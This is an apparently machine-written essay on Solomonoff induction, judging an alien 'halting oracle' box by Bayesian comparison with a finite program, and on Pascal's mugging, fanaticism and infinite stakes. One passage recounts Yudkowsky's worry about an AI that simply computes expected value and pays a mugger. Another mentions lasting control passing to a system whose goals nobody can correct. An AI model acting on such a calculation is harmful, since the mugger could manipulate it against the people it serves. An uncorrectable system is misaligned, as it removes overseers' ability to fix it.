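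Verifying the sheet would be very hard. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu established the exact first 64 bits of omega for one universal machine by combining a search through programs of up to 84 bits with mathematical proof. *Optimal asymptotic bounds on the oracle use in computations from Chaitin's Omega* (2016) explains that any theory with computable axioms can determine only finitely many digits. The time needed to approach omega by running programs also grows faster than every computable function, so even a correct sheet would soon be useless in practice.

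Suppose mathematicians confirm some of the sheet's digits of Omega over several generations. People would become more confident in the rest. Omega passes every computable test of randomness, so it may seem that Solomonoff induction would keep giving the next digit a 50% chance of matching the sheet.

That would be true only if the sheet were not among the predictor's observations. If it is, "confirmed digits match the sheet" is a short, computable rule. Suppose it takes 30 more bits to state than the rule that confirmed digits are like coin tosses. After 30 matches the two rules would have equal weight, and after 64 the matching rule would have about 17 billion times the weight of the other. (The digits would have to belong to a different universal machine, because the aliens could have copied the 64 published ones.) The mixture would then assign the next match as high a probability as we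 do.

People still disagree about the digits that nobody will ever confirm. On one view, a hypothesis is only a way of predicting observations, so nothing is missing. On the other, the 900th digit on the sheet is either right or wrong, and someone who correctly believes in the sheet knows something about the world even if no bet will ever depend on it. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks whether an AI that approximated the method might do as well as any other while lacking what we would consider correct beliefs. Yudkowsky's reply is a good answer to what the box will do next, but not to how likely the box is to be a hypercomputer, which is what the buyers wanted to know.

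### Fraud, a powerful program or an oracle

We can estimate that by comparing three explanations of the box. It might be a fraud that guesses, a finite but very powerful program that can answer anything we can check, or a true oracle. Suppose we give the program a prior of 10^−4, the oracle 10^−9 and the fraud nearly all the rest. We then ask the box yes-or-no questions whose answers we can check.

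A guesser has a chance of 2^−60, or about 9 × 10^−19, of getting all 60 answers right. The program and the oracle are both certain to get them right. The last row of the table comes from multiplying each prior by the matching chance, then dividing each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

| Correct answers | Guessing fraud | Powerful finite program | True oracle |
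|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10^−9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 9 × 10^−7 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 10^−5 |
| 60 | 9 × 10^−15 | 0.99999 | 10^−5 |

The oracle has become 10,000 times more probable, but only because the answers eliminated the fraud. The ratio of oracle to finite program was 10^−5 before the first question and is still 10^−5 after the sixtieth. A million more correct answers wouldn't change it, because both explanations predict them equally well.

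Hal Finney, a programmer on Dai's mailing list, noticed the difficulty within two days of the story. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, Finney (2005) suggested that the aliens might have found a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check. Their box could then pass any test whose answers we can check efficiently, and such a method is much easier to believe in than a halting oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem we gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

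The ratio would change a little if the finite program sometimes failed. If it got 99% of our questions right, about 1,150 correct answers in a row would make the oracle as probable as the program. But then we would have to consider better programs. For one that was right 99.9% of the time, it would take about ten times as many correct answers, and for one that could answer everything we could ever check, no number would be enough.

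### Using such numbers

Zero is the right probability for a contradiction, such as an ordinary program that decides the halting problem. For a claim that is merely incredible, a tiny positive probability is safer and barely worsens our predictions. Suppose we give a weight of 10^−9 to predictions that assume a true oracle and the rest to Solomonoff induction. By the same bound as before, including the oracle would add at most about 1.5 billionths of a bit to our total loss, however many predictions we made. If the box really was an oracle, our total loss would be at most 30 bits more than that of someone who had believed in it from the start.

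The calculation also shows why we must compare the claim with a finite rival. If we had compared the oracle only with the fraud, 60 correct answers would have left us almost certain that it was real. Anyone who presents evidence for a hypercomputer should therefore say what a very good ordinary computer would have done. If it would have done the same, the evidence supports both equally. Given AI's record on halting questions, a probability of 10^−4 may be too low for the powerful program. Raising it to 10^−2 would limit the oracle's probability to about one in ten million.

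Evidence can change the ratio only if one explanation makes that evidence more likely than the other does. As with the visitors' device, the best candidate is a well-tested physical theory of how the box works. If what physicists found inside were a million times more likely with an oracle than with a finite program, the ratio would rise from 10^−5 to 10, and the oracle would become the better explanation. The theory would need support from other experiments, because using it to justify the box's answers would be circular if those answers were the only evidence for it.

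### Objections to choosing a prior at all

A critic can fairly say that the figure of 10^−5 is made up. No answer from the box favours either of the last two explanations over the other, so the common Bayesian reply, that people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates, doesn't help here. Someone who began by thinking the oracle and the program equally likely would end up giving each a probability of one half. The figure therefore rests mainly on the judgement that every proposed hypercomputer needs physics for which we have no evidence.

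Measuring simplicity still requires judgement, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in instruction for consulting a halting oracle would make the oracle a very short hypothesis. Even among ordinary languages, Sterkenburg points out, two versions of Solomonoff's prior can give a particular string probabilities that differ by any factor, depending on which universal machines we choose. He argues that every learning method we could use must make restrictive assumptions, and that we would do better to examine those assumptions than to look for a universal prior.

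Others would refuse to give any number to a claim that no test can settle. This is reasonable if they mean that we can't defend choosing 10^−9 over 10^−12. But someone who rejects the aliens' claim has already judged it less likely than its rivals, and a rough number lets them check whether that judgement is consistent with their other beliefs.

We can also give the probability as a range. If informed people put the ratio of the oracle's probability to the finite program's anywhere from 10^−8 to 10^−3, then after 60 correct answers the oracle's probability would be between about one in a hundred million and one in a thousand. The fraud's probability would be negligible at both ends.

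## Deciding how much an untestable claim should count

Most people would ignore a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that a sealed box is a halting oracle. Whether they should depends on the stakes. The usual way to combine stakes with probabilities is to calculate the expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this rule, a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives is worth as much as saving ten for certain. We can therefore dismiss an improbable claim only if we know roughly how much could be at stake.

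### The cap that known physics sets

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom estimated that the resources our descendants could reach would support at least 10^35 biological human lives, or 10^58 if people can live as computer programs. In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Newberry notes that Bostrom's figures are deliberately low estimates of how many people could exist, not of how many we should expect. Newberry's own rough estimate of the expected number is 10^30.

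Bostrom's larger figure, 10^58 lives, is easy to check. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the book, it is based on at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^27 for each life. Over a century, that is about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Nobody knows how many a simulated brain would need, but if it needed a million times as many, there would still be enough for 10^52 lives.

Suppose that some act today has a probability of 10^−60 of making the difference between an empty future and a full one.

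| What limits the future | Lives at stake | Expected lives added |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's estimate for biological people | 10^35 | 10^−25 |
| Bostrom's estimate for digital people | 10^58 | 0.01 |
| Lloyd's 10^120 operations, all spent on digital people | 10^93 | 10^33 |
| Nothing | As many as anyone cares to name | As many as anyone cares to name |

With 10^58 lives at stake, the act is worth a hundredth of a life, less than almost any ordinary good deed. The third row shows that the answer depends heavily on which cap we use. No engineer could get near Lloyd's limit, but even if we use it as the cap, we can dismiss an act whose chance of making the difference is far below 10^−93.

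Exotic machines belong in the last row. An accelerating machine that completed infinitely many steps in a second could run infinitely many lives. A halting oracle only answers questions, so it would add no lives by itself. A finite computer larger than physics allows could raise the cap as high as anyone liked without computing anything uncomputable. Unlimited computing power upsets the calculation, whether or not it comes from a hypercomputer.

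Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the stakes of every decision are finite unless physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. In one of their examples, an economy growing 2% a year would reach 10^860 times its present size in 100,000 years, but the speed of light would confine us to the Milky Way for that long. Even if settlers could instantly turn the galaxy's whole mass into people who each produced a million dollars of value a year, everything we could invest today would return only about 0.08% a year.

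They grant a very small probability that the true laws of physics allow infinite value, which is enough to bring the problem back. Someone who is 99.9999999% sure that value is capped must still multiply the remaining billionth by an unlimited stake.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence even if it is unlikely, because the possible reward is infinite. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) showed that finite stakes, if large enough, can also outweigh a low probability. In its example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this arrow notation, 3↑↑3 means 3^(3^3), which is 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many 3s, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

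The threat is absurd, but Solomonoff induction penalises a hypothesis only for the length of its description. Adding another arrow to the notation for the number of victims takes only a few bits, so it divides the probability by a modest factor while increasing the number of victims beyond anything we could write out. However sceptical we are at first, the mugger can name a number large enough to outweigh our doubts. Yudkowsky would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he worried about an AI that simply did the calculation and acted on it.

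Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day. Pascal gives a tenfold repayment one chance in a thousand, and a 2,000-fold repayment much less. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the probability that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10^18 extra happy days in return. The expected gain is

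10^18 × 10^−16 − 1 = 99 days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal rightly finds the mugger's promises less likely as the sums of money grow, but he may be wrong to stop doing so once the mugger appeals to magic. If the probability he assigned fell at least as fast as the promises grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But Pascal would need a reason for it to fall that fast. Refusing to believe in magic isn't enough either, because *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging from plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

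### Ways to refuse, and what they cost

One solution is to hold that value has an upper limit. If no outcome can be worth more than *U*, a probability *p* of any outcome can't be worth more than *p* × *U*. If *U* is ten billion lives, Pascal's 10^−16 probability that the mugger will keep his word is worth at most a millionth of a life, however much the mugger promises.

The objection is that our distance from the limit can depend on things we can't influence. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that if remote galaxies were already full of happy lives, the total might be close to the limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have only trivial value. They also doubt that suffering has such a limit, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

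Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled way to set the threshold but admits that the choice remains somewhat arbitrary. The rule also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. A one-half chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different versions of those years, each improbable enough to be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties.

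Thresholds also fail when many people use them. If a million factories each ignore a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have a disaster.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a third response, the leverage penalty, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. If one person in a population of *N* can decide the fate of all the others, a randomly chosen member has a 1/*N* chance of being that person. Anyone told that *N* lives depend on them should therefore multiply the story's probability by about 1/*N*. Multiplying by the *N* lives at stake cancels this penalty, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

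Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could apply even to hypotheses probable enough to deserve attention. For example, people alive today may be able to affect whether 10^58 others ever live, which would require nothing beyond known physics. The penalty on this hypothesis is 10^−58, and overcoming it would take about 193 bits of evidence, as much as correctly predicting 193 coin tosses in a row. Philosophers also dispute the penalty's assumption that we may treat ourselves as random members of the whole population.

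The last response is to accept the conclusion. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the view that a gamble with any probability of success above zero, however small, is better than a guaranteed good outcome, however large, if the gamble's finite prize is great enough. In its main example, which uses speculative physics, someone can give $2,000 either to save one person from malaria or to fund research on computers made of positronium, in which an electron is paired with its antiparticle. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers might run infinitely many blissful lives. On Wilkinson's view, funding the research is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, in which case the donor would almost certainly let someone die and achieve nothing in return.

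Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive but distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. That result is a good reason not to rely on intuition alone, but it doesn't show that intuition is wrong in this case.

### Why every option costs something

Beckstead and Thomas show that even a cleverer theory can't avoid the drawbacks. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of getting 10^50,000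 years.

Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every trade, because doing so gives up a certain good for almost no chance of anything. Stopping at any point is timid, since it means refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

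Wilkinson's view is reckless, meaning that it would give up any sure gain, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. Putting a limit on value leads to timidity, which means passing up arbitrarily large potential gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The repaired version of ignoring small probabilities has the same problem. Hanson's penalty lowers the probability of claims that one person can affect a huge number of others. It doesn't help in the example where a devil repeatedly offers to swap your ticket for one with a slightly smaller chance of a much longer life, because the example stipulates each ticket's probability.

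Beckstead and Thomas give a case that makes timidity harder to defend as mere caution. A raffle has a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved version would save 10,000, but its mechanism fails 1% of the time, in which case it saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 such steps, the raffle saves 10^1,003 people with a probability of 0.099 and nobody if the mechanism fails. Each step seems clearly worthwhile, but a timid theory can imply that the final raffle is not better than the original.

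If the limit on value is high enough, a timid theory will give the same answers as ordinary expected-value reasoning for most of the choices people face. That makes it easier to accept than recklessness, unless the universe already contains enough happy lives to bring the total value near the limit.

### Infinite stakes

Expected value calculations stop giving useful answers when values are infinite. A 99% chance of an infinite good has an infinite expected value, and so does a chance of 10^−60, so the two rank equally. If an act might also lead to infinite suffering, we have to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no definite result. If we can't completely rule out an infinite outcome for anything we do, these problems affect every choice.

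We could still rank options by always preferring the one with the higher probability of an infinite good. But then the slightest difference in that probability would outweigh any finite benefit, and saving a million people would matter only when the probabilities were equal. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession and show that reckless theories lead to it.

An expected value can also be infinite when every possible outcome is finite. Suppose a machine saves 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of lives saved, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the expected number is infinite.

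Sandberg and Manheim reply that only the stakes our choices can change should count, and on known physics those are finite even if the universe is infinite. They add that maximising expected value makes most sense for gambles we repeat, where gains and losses average out, whereas the question of which physical laws are true has one answer. Wilkinson answers a similar objection by saying that many people are making moral decisions, so even very long shots will eventually succeed. That works for independent gambles, but a thousand projects that depend on the same undiscovered law will all fail if the law doesn't exist.

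### When opposite speculations cancel

A well-known answer to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards believers, we can imagine one who rewards only atheists. With no evidence either way, the two cancel out. One reader of Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about the mugger. For all we know, typing QWERTYUIOP could cause endless deaths in a larger world that is simulating ours, but it could equally well prevent them, so we have no reason to avoid typing it.

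This works for the keyboard because everything we know fits both possibilities equally well. The mugger's case is less clear. Another reader observed that people keep their word more often than chance, which makes paying slightly more likely to save the victims than to kill them. Someone else replied that a person who starts with an outrageous lie for profit doesn't deserve that trust.

Yudkowsky had already noticed that the probabilities need to cancel exactly. Suppose that 10^58 lives are at stake, that two opposite possibilities each have a probability of about 10^−40, and that one is more likely by one part in a billion. The difference is still worth

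10^58 × 10^−49 = 10^9 lives.

But nobody can estimate such probabilities to one part in a billion, or even to within a factor of a thousand. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), which continues Bostrom's story, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates. If we can't name a reason why one possibility is more likely, any figure for the difference would be invented, and it seems better to treat the two as equal. Doing so ignores any small difference between them, so it has some of the same drawbacks as a threshold.

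An asymmetry should count when someone can identify it, such as a known mechanism that works in only one direction or a record of similar claims coming true. For example, we know how nuclear war could prevent future people from existing, and nobody has an equally good account of how it would create more of them. Speculation that war might please whoever is simulating us doesn't cancel out this asymmetry.

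### Four questions to ask

We can often avoid choosing between recklessness and timidity by asking four questions about a claim.

1. **Does it change any present choice?** If we would do the same thing whether or not the claim is true, we can leave it out of the decision.
2. **Is there an opposite claim with equal support?** If so, the two cancel, and the ordinary consequences of the act should decide.
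3. **Would research settle it?** Research that only makes the probability much higher or lower can still be worth paying for.
4. **Can the decision wait?** If it can, we should normally wait until we know more.

Someone might claim that a future mind will use a hypercomputer to create endless happy lives if we give our spare money to whoever promises to build one. Believing this would affect what we do now, since the money could buy malaria nets instead. But the donation might equally well hasten a hypercomputer that creates endless suffering. We couldn't find out through research which is more likely, because nobody has a working design or knows who would control the finished machine. The lack of a design also means the decision can wait. We should set the claim aside, accepting that we will have lost something if it is true.

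The physics behind Wilkinson's example is different because astronomers can test part of it. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a civilisation could compute for ever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods, provided that the universe expands in the right way. This matters to anyone deciding whether to fund positronium computers, although the computers would not need to be built for a very long time. The evidence leans against endless computing because the expansion is speeding up, which would limit us to a finite amount if dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, stays constant. In 2025, researchers on the DESI galaxy survey reported hints that dark energy may be weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery.

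This justifies some research, such as having a few theorists work out what different measurements would mean for endless computation, since astronomers already have other reasons to make those measurements. It doesn't justify taking money from malaria nets to design computers for a kind of universe we probably don't live in.

When research can't help and the decision can't wait, we have to accept one of the drawbacks described above. Sandberg and Manheim mention a compromise for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, which treats the theories like parties bargaining in a parliament so that none can control every decision. A charity could do something similar by limiting long shots to 1% of its budget. The figure would be arbitrary, but a mugger could never get more than that by naming a larger number.

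### Keeping options open

A simple example shows why it can pay to wait. Suppose a project costs 100 units and will return 1,000 if a physical claim is true, which has a probability of 1%. Starting now loses 90 units on average. If a test that costs 1 unit would settle the question, we could pay for the test and build only if the claim turns out to be true. On average, this gains

0.01 × (1,000 − 100) − 1 = 8 units.

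None of these numbers is enormous, so the argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability of a vast reward.

But we can use what we learn only if we are still able to act on it. Human extinction would permanently end that ability, and so might giving lasting control to a system whose goals nobody could correct. Both would be terrible even without assuming any exotic physics. Newberry estimates that even if people never leave Earth, we can expect at least 100 trillion future lives, based on 11 billion people a century for a million years.

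Wei Dai's advice about richer universes rests on the same idea. A reviewer of *Beyond Astronomical Waste* added that people with twenty-first-century brains shouldn't take actions aimed mainly at other universes. The reviewer also thought becoming better at philosophy might be one of humanity's most important goals.

Waiting has downsides too. People are dying of malaria now, and suns are, in Bostrom's words, "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Keeping an option open is worth a sacrifice only if we might one day learn enough to use it. If no theory or observation could ever bear on a claim, we will learn nothing about it by waiting, so we shouldn't give up much to keep that option open.
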